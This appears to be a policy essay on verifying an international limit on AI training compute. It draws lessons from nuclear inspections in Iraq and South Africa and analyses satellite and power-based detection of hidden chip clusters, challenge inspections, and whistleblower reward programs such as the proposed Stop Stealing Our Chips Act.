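Nuclear inspectors call a state's declaration correct if the state has everything it listed, and complete if it left nothing out. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews published by the US national laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall settling on these two words in the early 1990s. Counting, sampling and identity checks test correctness. Completeness is harder to test, because inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

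### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program for about a decade while the IAEA was inspecting the country. Before 1991, inspectors could enter only four locations at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings, according to PNNL. An earth wall more than 30 meters high blocked the view from outside. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) reports that Iraq developed most of its secret activities in undeclared buildings at the same site. The agency consistently rated Iraq's compliance "exemplary", according to testimony in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, and the rating was accurate for the locations the agency inspected.

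After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq responded in April 1991 by declaring only the nuclear material it had declared before, according to FAS, a US scientists' group. In mid-May, a team of inspectors photographed a plant at Tarmiya that looked like a chemical works. A veteran of the American wartime bomb project said the photographs showed two halls, one for enriching uranium to about 5 percent and the other for enriching it further. On the next inspection, Iraqi soldiers fired shots as inspectors photographed a truck carrying a huge magnet from an enrichment machine. In July, Iraq submitted a new declaration, in which it admitted that Tarmiya was for enriching uranium.

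Inspectors with free access needed about two months to expose the outline of Iraq's program, but the rest took years. Baute notes that the Security Council allowed 45 days for destroying the banned equipment and materials, but the work lasted until early 1994. Iraq handed over many of its documents on centrifuges and weapon design only in August 1995, after the official who had supervised the programs left the country.

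The closest equivalent for chips is an undeclared hall at a declared data center. The site already has the power lines, cooling and staff, so nothing would look odd from outside. Baker and colleagues treat hidden clusters inside known data centers as a separate problem from those elsewhere. Floor-plan and power checks on ordinary visits make clusters inside known data centers easier to find, provided inspectors can enter every building on a campus.

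### Fifteen years of South African records

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. To judge whether the declaration was complete, inspectors had to work out how much the country's enrichment plants had produced since the 1970s. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the work, which ran from December 1991 to August 1992.

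The rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but the operators still had about fifteen years' worth. Inspectors spot-checked these for consistency and studied the periods when output had changed. They compared declared production with electricity use, for which they had data from 1980, and measured samples of the uranium. They also visited dismantled plants, a waste store and an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. According to PNNL, they had laboratories in several countries date samples of the paper and ink to check that nobody had forged the records.

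The balances for both enrichment plants showed an "apparent discrepancy", which the agency thought might be due to poor measurement. In September 1992 it reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, South Africa revealed that it had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. The inventory had been accurate, since it included the uranium from the weapons and the treaty did not require South Africa to say what the uranium had been for. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that outside observers had already guessed. But the inspectors' report had not mentioned a weapons program, even though they had been given access to every place they asked to see.

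Kelley, who took part in the later inspections, reports that inspectors understood the dismantled program within six months. They finished verifying the original declaration in 1995. Although the state cooperated and its program was small, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

South Africa's records survived by luck, so governments planning a chip treaty could order companies to keep old purchase, electricity and repair files from the day negotiations begin. One of South Africa's conditions was that inspectors would not investigate its foreign suppliers. Governments could not accept that condition in a chip treaty, because a chip count depends on sellers' records.

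### How large a site has to be before it shows

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well outsiders could find an undeclared data center. The most useful clue is cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
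| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any business; it fits in a 12-meter container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out, although the equipment for a 1,000-chip site does not.

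Koopmanschap and Barten also cite tests of a program that Joshua Clymer trained to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained. Four sites are also too few to establish how often the program misses small ones, since a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

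Power use is a weaker clue. Data centers draw a steady load day and night, but so do cold stores, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A data center's owner can also generate electricity on site, leaving no utility record.

None of these results assumes deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if people try to hide chips, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They think about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace owners, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

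Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect sales records, inspections and informants to reveal clusters that satellites miss. They agree that satellites work best above 10,000 H100-equivalents and cannot be relied on at 1,000, but their timetable calls for authorities to be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 by day 10. Their treaty would also forbid deliberate concealment from other countries' satellites, so disguising a cooling plant would itself be a violation.

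This optimism is reasonable for companies, which bought their chips openly and have no practice in deceiving intelligence agencies. It is much less reasonable for a state that began hiding chips before the treaty took effect. The inspectors in South Africa needed nine months even with the government's cooperation, and ten days is hardly enough time to request sales records, let alone reconcile them. Meeting the day-10 deadline therefore depends almost entirely on how many large clusters governments have found before the treaty starts.

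### What a hidden stock could do

The time a set of chips needs for a training run is roughly

time in seconds = training operations / (number of chips × 10^15).

The invented country in the earlier accounting example had 36,900 unaccounted-for chips. If each were an H100, they could perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit, in 10^24 / (36,900 × 10^15) = 27,100 seconds, or about 7.5 hours.

| Hidden chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
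|---|---|---|---|
| 36,900 | 4.5 minutes | 7.5 hours | 31 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | Nearly 4 months | 32 years |

The formula assumes, as before, that each chip does 8-bit arithmetic at half an H100's peak speed, or about 10^15 operations per second. A developer who used 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak would need about two and a half times as long: 19 hours with the 36,900 chips, 29 days with 1,000 and nearly ten months with 100. The formula also assumes that every chip works and that fast links connect them all. A real project would take longer still, because developers run many experiments before the final training run.

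The assumption about networking is the most likely to fail. In one building, 36,900 chips would draw about 37 megawatts, enough to stand out. Spread over eight sites, they would draw less than 5 megawatts per site, below the level at which the classifier worked, but they would have to exchange results over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to manage this at an acceptable cost. They argue that even if splitting a run among 20 data centers made it 30 percent more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it. Even if the split slowed the chips to a tenth of their normal speed, the 36,900 would still reach 10^24 operations in just over three days.

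Splitting the chips does create a new clue. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a cluster's training traffic normally stays inside the building, where no outsider can see it. Eight sites training one model would have to send some of that traffic over outside lines. A state could use its own military fiber, but a company would probably have to rent capacity from a telecom firm that keeps records.

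### Ranking the leads

Searchers would start with far more suspicious buildings than they could visit. Suppose 10,000 buildings in a country draw about a megawatt around the clock, and ten of them each contain 1,000 undeclared chips. Suppose also that a check of power records flags nine of those ten, along with 5 percent of the other buildings, or about 500. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged buildings would contain undeclared chips.

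Suppose investigators then compare the list with purchases of chillers and fast network switches. If this second check flags 80 percent of the remaining hidden sites and 2 percent of the buildings without hidden chips, the list shrinks to 17 buildings, about seven of which hide chips. Investigators could easily visit that many. But the method works this well only if the two clues are independent, and an owner who used a private generator and bought equipment through a front company would escape both checks.

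Large power users are few enough to visit one by one. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter, in case someone has secretly turned one into a data center. They think governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. A military site could still avoid the grid by using naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 of them, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more.

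Interviews can reveal what cameras and utility records miss. Scher and colleagues would question the electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers a data center needs, as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well this would work, since it depends on whether accomplices can lie without being caught. Asking several people separately about the same delivery would make a false story harder to maintain. Inspectors also need to choose whom they interview. Until August 1995, Iraq usually offered inspectors only a spokesperson for each technical subject.

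In a sting, undercover officers might offer 64 used H100s that do not appear on the register and see who wants them and where. Scher and colleagues rate stings as very useful for finding clusters of about 100 chips or fewer. They would run stings mainly at home, because an undercover operation in another country would violate that country's sovereignty. Stings would do little against a government's own project, because it would not need to buy chips from strangers.

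Some leads will be false, and a few will be invented. Baute found human sources especially difficult in Iraq, because anyone could embellish a story or make one up, and inspectors outside the country could not check it. Between November 2002 and early March 2003, inspectors found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in 247 inspections at 147 Iraqi sites. Their finding was correct, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

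### Challenge inspections

Article X of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, declared or not. A member presents credible information, the Executive Council approves the visit by consensus, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 visits a year.

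The need for consensus is a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty's voting rule is better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. On a council of two, the same rule would let an inspection proceed unless both countries objected.

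A council debate would also warn the accused. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers weighing about 16 metric tons in total, which a few trucks could remove overnight. A single truck could carry away a container with 100 chips. The accuser should therefore have the site under watch before making the request. Even if nothing leaves, 36,900 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run three times in 24 hours, although inspectors would still find the chips.

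The limit of 20 visits a year is low. The inspectors in Iraq carried out twelve times as many in under four months. A host could also use up the 20 visits by making innocent buildings look suspicious, for example by running electric heaters day and night, so visits that uncover a deliberate decoy should not count toward the limit.

Challenge inspections still need some limit, because a rival could use them to see inside military bases or disrupt a competitor's business. The chemical weapons treaty allows its council to consider making a member pay for an abusive request. Keeping each visit narrow would also help. Inspectors only need to find out whether AI chips are present, and Scher and colleagues point out that anyone standing inside a large data center can tell what it is. The host could cover unrelated equipment on the same terms as in an ordinary inspection.

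Countries may also be too cautious to use the procedure at all. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. The IAEA has a similar right to "special inspections", but according to Kelley it has failed to use it, with two minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding a special inspection amounts to a public accusation and can start a crisis. The agency prefers voluntary "transparency visits", which a state can accept without admitting that anything is wrong. A chip treaty could make visits to undeclared buildings less provocative by choosing a few buildings at random each month, so that being chosen would not imply guilt.

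### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because new chips come from a few known factories, while modest data centers are hard to spot. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide it. More than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors who searched every data center would spend most of their time at irrelevant sites, some of which run classified government networks.

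This argument is strong for new chips, but inspectors cannot follow a chip from the factory if it disappeared two years before the treaty. They still have to search for buildings to find such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten make a related argument for acting early. If the treaty keeps all new chips under control, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors are searching for a fixed number of chips that slowly wear out.

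The smallest site worth searching for keeps shrinking as algorithms improve. At the rate cited earlier, a factor of three each year, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Its site would shrink from one that satellites can usually find to one that fits in a shipping container. Distributed training lowers the size further, because each site needs to hold only some of the chips.

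Chip failures would not offset gains in training efficiency. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, 36,900 hidden chips would fall to about 23,000 in five years. If training also became three times as efficient each year, those 23,000 could do as much training as more than 5 million chips can today.

Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can indefinitely prevent violations of a fixed size. They would use verification to watch the most advanced AI and gain time to prepare defenses before others catch up. That would not satisfy supporters of a halt, who want to prevent dangerous systems from being built at all. Scher and colleagues would instead ban research into better training methods, so that the threshold falls more slowly. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret research effort. But a small one might involve only a few people with ordinary computers, and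 the best chance of discovering it may be a report from one of them.

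## Rewards for whistleblowers and reporting by the public

A hidden cluster needs people to buy the chips, wire the building, maintain the cooling, run the servers and decide what to train. An owner who avoids detection through satellite images and power records still has to employ these people, and any of them could report the cluster.

Whistleblowers can report different things depending on their role. An electrician may know a site's address and power supply but not whether the site is on the register. A buyer knows who sold the chips, and a researcher knows what the chips are computing, which seals and cameras cannot record. Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers both to find chips and to check that nobody is doing forbidden research.

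Insiders can also show what a company knew. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains that US exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge. An employee's copy of an email might provide that evidence, which shipping records rarely do.

### Citizen reporting in nuclear disarmament

Arms-control writers call this kind of monitoring societal verification. WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* traces it to Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, who proposed "inspection by the people" in the late 1950s. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War. His *Societal Verification* (1993) reasoned that checks that are 90 to 95 percent effective are enough for most weapons but not for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, because a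 state with even a few hidden bombs could blackmail the others. Much the same reasoning applies to a halt on AI development.

Rotblat wanted the treaty to make reporting both a right and a legal duty, so that telling an international body about a violation would no longer be treason. Bohn would also have made it a crime to keep a violation secret. With chips, that could backfire, because a technician who hesitated for a month would already have committed an offense and would have a reason never to report it. It would be better to give everyone the right to report and impose the duty only on managers who sign declarations.

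Rotblat's main evidence that people would report their own governments is a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. Clear majorities in every country favored a duty to report secret bomb-making, and at least half of those polled said they would do it themselves. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84 percent, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But saying yes to a pollster is easy, and the respondents didn't have to risk their jobs or prison to do it.

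Governments have been less enthusiastic about citizen reporting. Negotiators of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" on it but did not agree to include one. Later researchers put more weight on data than on informants. NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* examines social media analysis and commercial satellite images, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* raises the possibility of volunteers collecting data with sensors attached to their phones. Photographs of chillers, crates and serial numbers would be more useful for finding chips, which a radiation sensor would not detect.

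Outside experts have already exposed one large violation involving chips. According to Lawfare, the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei Ascend chip appeared to come from TSMC, which US rules barred from making it. TSMC then reported the violation to the US authorities, but it had already shipped millions of chips. IAPS's *Issue Brief* reports that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. These were enough for over a million of its Ascend 910C accelerators.

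### How long a secret lasts

Suppose 200 people know about a hidden cluster, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 0.99, so the secret survives the year with probability 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. With *n* people, an annual reporting probability *q* and *t* years, the formula is

probability of survival = (1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

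The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Secret survives one year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 1% each | 13% | 0.2% |
| Compartments: only 20 people know enough to report, 1% each | 82% | 55% |
| Fear or loyalty: 200 people, 0.1% each | 82% | 55% |
| Compartments and fear: 20 people, 0.1% each | 98% | 94% |
| Correlated behavior: an even chance that all 200 are at 0% or all are at 2% | 51% | 50% |

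An owner can compartmentalize a project by telling each worker as little as possible. An electrician who thinks the building is a cold store, for example, has nothing to report. A project that used AI agents to run its servers and do its research would also need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

In the last row, the average chance is still 1 percent, but people no longer decide independently, because colleagues hear the same justification for the project and fear the same boss, and the owner may have picked them all for their loyalty. If nobody has reported after a year, there is a 98 percent chance that the group is one in which nobody ever will, so waiting longer barely helps.

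One real case suggests that 1 percent is too high. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona. About 150 people had access to the underground building where he had worked, and it had been operating for about 20 years. One disclosure in 3,000 person-years is about 0.03 percent per person per year. At that rate, a secret shared by 200 people would have a 94 percent chance of lasting a year. A single case cannot settle the figure, and this estimate is probably too high because it is based on a secret that came out. On the other hand, the rate could be higher where workers are offered rewards and protection for talking, since Israel offered neither and sent Vanunu to prison for 18 years.

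Even a small chance that each insider will report can deter an owner from hiding chips. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 H100s and a forbidden project worth $100 million, hiding the chips was profitable if the chance of discovery was below 57 percent. If 200 insiders each had an independent 0.42 percent chance of reporting within a year, the chance of discovery in that year would reach 57 percent. With 20 insiders, each would need about a 4 percent chance of reporting.

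### What keeps insiders quiet

AI companies have given their staff strong financial reasons to stay silent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

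They also pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of the law, but the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. A chip treaty would largely solve that problem, because an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, and an employee would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

Retaliation is harder to deal with because an employer can always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection. Whether or not that is true, coworkers who saw the dismissal may have become less willing to speak up.

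### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill now before Congress, would have BIS pay people who report export violations. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, and its text is in the Congressional Record (2026). IAPS notes that the bill is modeled on the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

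| Term | Senate-passed bill | SEC program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any individual, including foreigners, except people on certain US blacklists and federal employees doing their jobs | Individuals, including foreigners |
| Award | 10% to 30% of the fine collected | 10% to 30% of the money collected |
| Smallest case that qualifies | No minimum | More than $1 million in penalties |
| Must the agency pay? | No | Yes, if the case meets the conditions |
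| Anonymity | Allowed, but BIS may require a name before it pays | Allowed through a lawyer, who must give a name before payment |
| Remedy for retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs | The same |

Informants must supply information that BIS does not already have, based on their own knowledge or analysis. To be eligible for an award, they must submit it under penalty of perjury. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would also have to update the informant at least every 90 days.

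The bill forbids officials to reveal who made a report, but it has exceptions. BIS would have to give a defendant the informant's name if a public proceeding required it. BIS could also share the file with foreign police if the Commerce Department considered their promises of confidentiality adequate. An informant in a small country may reasonably worry about which local officials will read the file.

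Protection against retaliation would also be weaker abroad. A worker punished for reporting could sue in a US district court, but that may be of little use to an employee of a Malaysian reseller. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a similar protection in securities law did not cover a compliance officer whom Siemens had dismissed in China.

Compliance staff and internal auditors would normally receive no reward for reporting what they learn at work. Super Micro's compliance team noticed the suspicious orders in the dummy-server case, so this rule could exclude some of the best-placed witnesses. The bill makes exceptions for employees who reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, or who reported the problem internally at least 120 days earlier. The first exception would probably have applied at Super Micro. The second requires too long a wait for a halt on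 AI development, because 1,000 H100s could complete ten training runs of 10^24 FLOP in 120 days.

The payment rules also have a flaw. The bill says the program should reward information that leads to a fine or to the forfeiture of property, but it sets awards only as a share of fines. Someone who led agents to a warehouse full of smuggled chips could get nothing if the government seized the chips but never collected a fine.

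The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of the whistleblower bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Kean proposed adding the bill to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. But it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to include, which are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If the whistleblower bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

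In the meantime, an informant can turn to the Treasury Department's reward program for money laundering and sanctions violations. IAPS points out that the program pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so an informant whose tip led only to a BIS fine would receive nothing.

### What the securities program has achieved

In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid $255 million to 47 people. More than 14,000 of the tips came from two people. Since the program began in 2011, fewer than one tip in 200 has led to an award. The share of useful tips must be higher, because a tip can help in a case too small to qualify for an award, and recent tips may still lead to payments.

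According to IAPS, the program helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade and received reports from over 130 countries. IAPS also cites research suggesting that the program has reduced accounting fraud and insider trading, but calls the evidence tentative. Three quarters of the whistleblowers in 2021 had first tried to raise the problem inside their companies, which suggests that many were not acting mainly for money.

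BIS would have much less money to offer in a typical year. IAPS reports that the median annual total of penalties for export violations since 2011 was $29 million. If tips had led to all of those penalties, the awards would have totaled $2.9 million to $8.7 million. A single large case could change this. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine over the Huawei chips, and 30 percent of that would be $300 million.

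BIS has no whistleblower reward program yet. The clearest chip smuggling case that began with a tip is in Singapore. According to IAPS, an anonymous report there led to the arrest of three people in March 2025 over $390 million of AI servers. Tips may also have started some American cases, but prosecutors seldom explain in indictments what prompted an investigation.

### Designing rewards for chips

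Tips about chips should be easier to check than tips about accounting fraud. The best ones would include an address, a photograph of a serial number or a delivery note, which inspectors could compare within minutes with the register and the list of missing chips. A worker who suspects that a site is undeclared should be able to send its address to a hotline and leave the comparison to the staff. If the hotline received 25,000 tips a year and the first check of each took two hours, this work would require about 31 full-time employees.

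Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, partly because he feared that a government planning a violation would flood the system with false ones. That rule makes less sense for chips, because a valid serial number from a missing server is good evidence no matter who sends it, and requiring names would deter the people in the most danger. Hotline staff can ask for a name when they pay a reward and, as the Senate bill allows, block people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible. Inspectors could limit malicious reports about competitors by requiring some physical evidence before they enter a building.

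IAPS considers it highly unlikely that people would stage violations to collect rewards, because the money comes from the wrongdoer's fine. This reasoning is convincing for a small smuggler but less so for a large company, where a salesperson could arrange an illegal sale and have a friend report it, and the employer would pay the fine. Investigators should look for links between the informant and whoever arranged the sale.

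Linking the award to the fine also gives insiders a reason to wait. Suppose a company smuggles $10 million of servers each month, and the fine is twice the value of the shipments. An insider who reports after one month and receives the maximum 30 percent gets $6 million. One who waits six months and receives the minimum 10 percent gets $12 million. Under the Senate bill, officials would have to consider timeliness when they set the award, but in this example even cutting it from the maximum to the minimum would leave the insider better off for waiting. The main deterrent to waiting is that someone else may report first and leave the insider with nothing.

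A better rule would calculate the award without counting any shipment made more than, say, 30 days after the insider learned of the scheme, so that waiting longer would not increase it. The insider would have to swear to that date, and investigators could check it against emails and access logs.

There may also be no fine to share if a shell company or a government owns the hidden cluster. The program could then pay a fixed share of the value of the chips that inspectors recover. At 10 percent, a person who revealed the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example, worth $20 million, would receive $2 million. Rotblat describes a different solution for governments, which the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1961. The accused state would pay the informant $1 million, tax free, and get it back if the information proved wrong. A government that denied the accusation would probably refuse to pay, so a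 fund that members fill in advance would be more reliable.

People who took part in a smuggling scheme often know the most about it. Under the Senate bill, they could receive an award but could still be prosecuted. A broker would have to weigh the award against the risk of prison, unless the government also offered the kind of amnesty discussed earlier for holders of smuggled chips.

### Informants in other countries

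Intelligence agencies also pay foreigners to reveal their governments' secrets, so a state could call a reward program subversion. This objection is strongest against a national program such as the American one, because China has not consented to BIS paying informants there. But that program rewards reports of violations of US export law, and many potential informants work in third countries such as Singapore, whose authorities have acted on a tip.

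Under a treaty, members could agree to such reports in advance. Rotblat quotes a 1960 plan by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn that would have barred countries from punishing anyone for reporting a violation to the United Nations. The UN would have arranged rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. A chip treaty could pay for reports of secret American and Chinese clusters on equal terms, from a common fund. Either government would then find it harder to describe the program as a rival's spy operation.

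Article X of the draft treaty requires members to protect people who report violations but leaves payment optional. There are good reasons not to require payment. Rotblat thought that reporting should come from a sense of moral obligation and that money could encourage false reports. A government might also agree to protect informants but refuse to sign a treaty that guaranteed payment to citizens who informed on it. But people who risked their careers or prison to report a violation would not know whether they would be paid. The technical body could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its payment terms before it receives any reports.

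A government's promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce, because the government could charge an informant with an unrelated crime or argue that the report contained military secrets the treaty did not cover. A Chinese engineer would face this risk, and so would an American with a security clearance who revealed a classified cluster. The treaty should count any such prosecution as a suspected violation and have an independent panel review it.

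Asylum is more dependable, as long as the informant can leave before the government learns of the report. It has to cover close relatives, whom the government could otherwise punish. A neutral country would be a better host than the accused state's main rival, because the informant would be harder to dismiss as a defector. The case of the Iraqi official Hussein Kamel shows both the value of people who leave and the danger they face. His departure in August 1995 led Iraq to hand over its weapons documents, but he returned the following February and was killed within days.

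Secure reporting channels are also hard to provide where the government monitors the internet, since connecting to the hotline could attract attention. Inspectors could instead hold a short private interview with every employee at each site they visit, so that nobody stood out by talking to them. These interviews would not reach staff at undeclared sites, who would need to make contact through an embassy or while traveling abroad. A small office with no staff from the accused country should keep informants' names. When inspectors act on a tip, they should also visit several other buildings in the same week, because visiting only a building that three people knew about would point to the source.

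Rotblat accepted the general view that citizen reporting would probably fail in a dictatorship, but thought a treaty could change that. A country such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq would either refuse to join, and face sanctions and import controls, or join and allow international monitoring offices on its territory. A few genuine reports to those offices would be enough to start an investigation. Rotblat underestimated how easily a police state can watch who enters such an office. If fear cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.01 percent a year, a secret known to 200 people would have a 98 percent chance of being kept each year.

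Reports about China would be more likely to come from people outside the country, such as brokers, shippers and foreign equipment suppliers. They could reveal a cluster built with smuggled Nvidia chips, but would know much less about one that a Chinese state agency built with Huawei chips and domestic equipment. Beijing could therefore expect to learn more from American insiders than Washington could from Chinese ones. American officials would have to rely more on inspections and their own intelligence. Chinese officials might see the program as mainly exposing American secrets to them, which would make it easier for Beijing to accept than for Congress.
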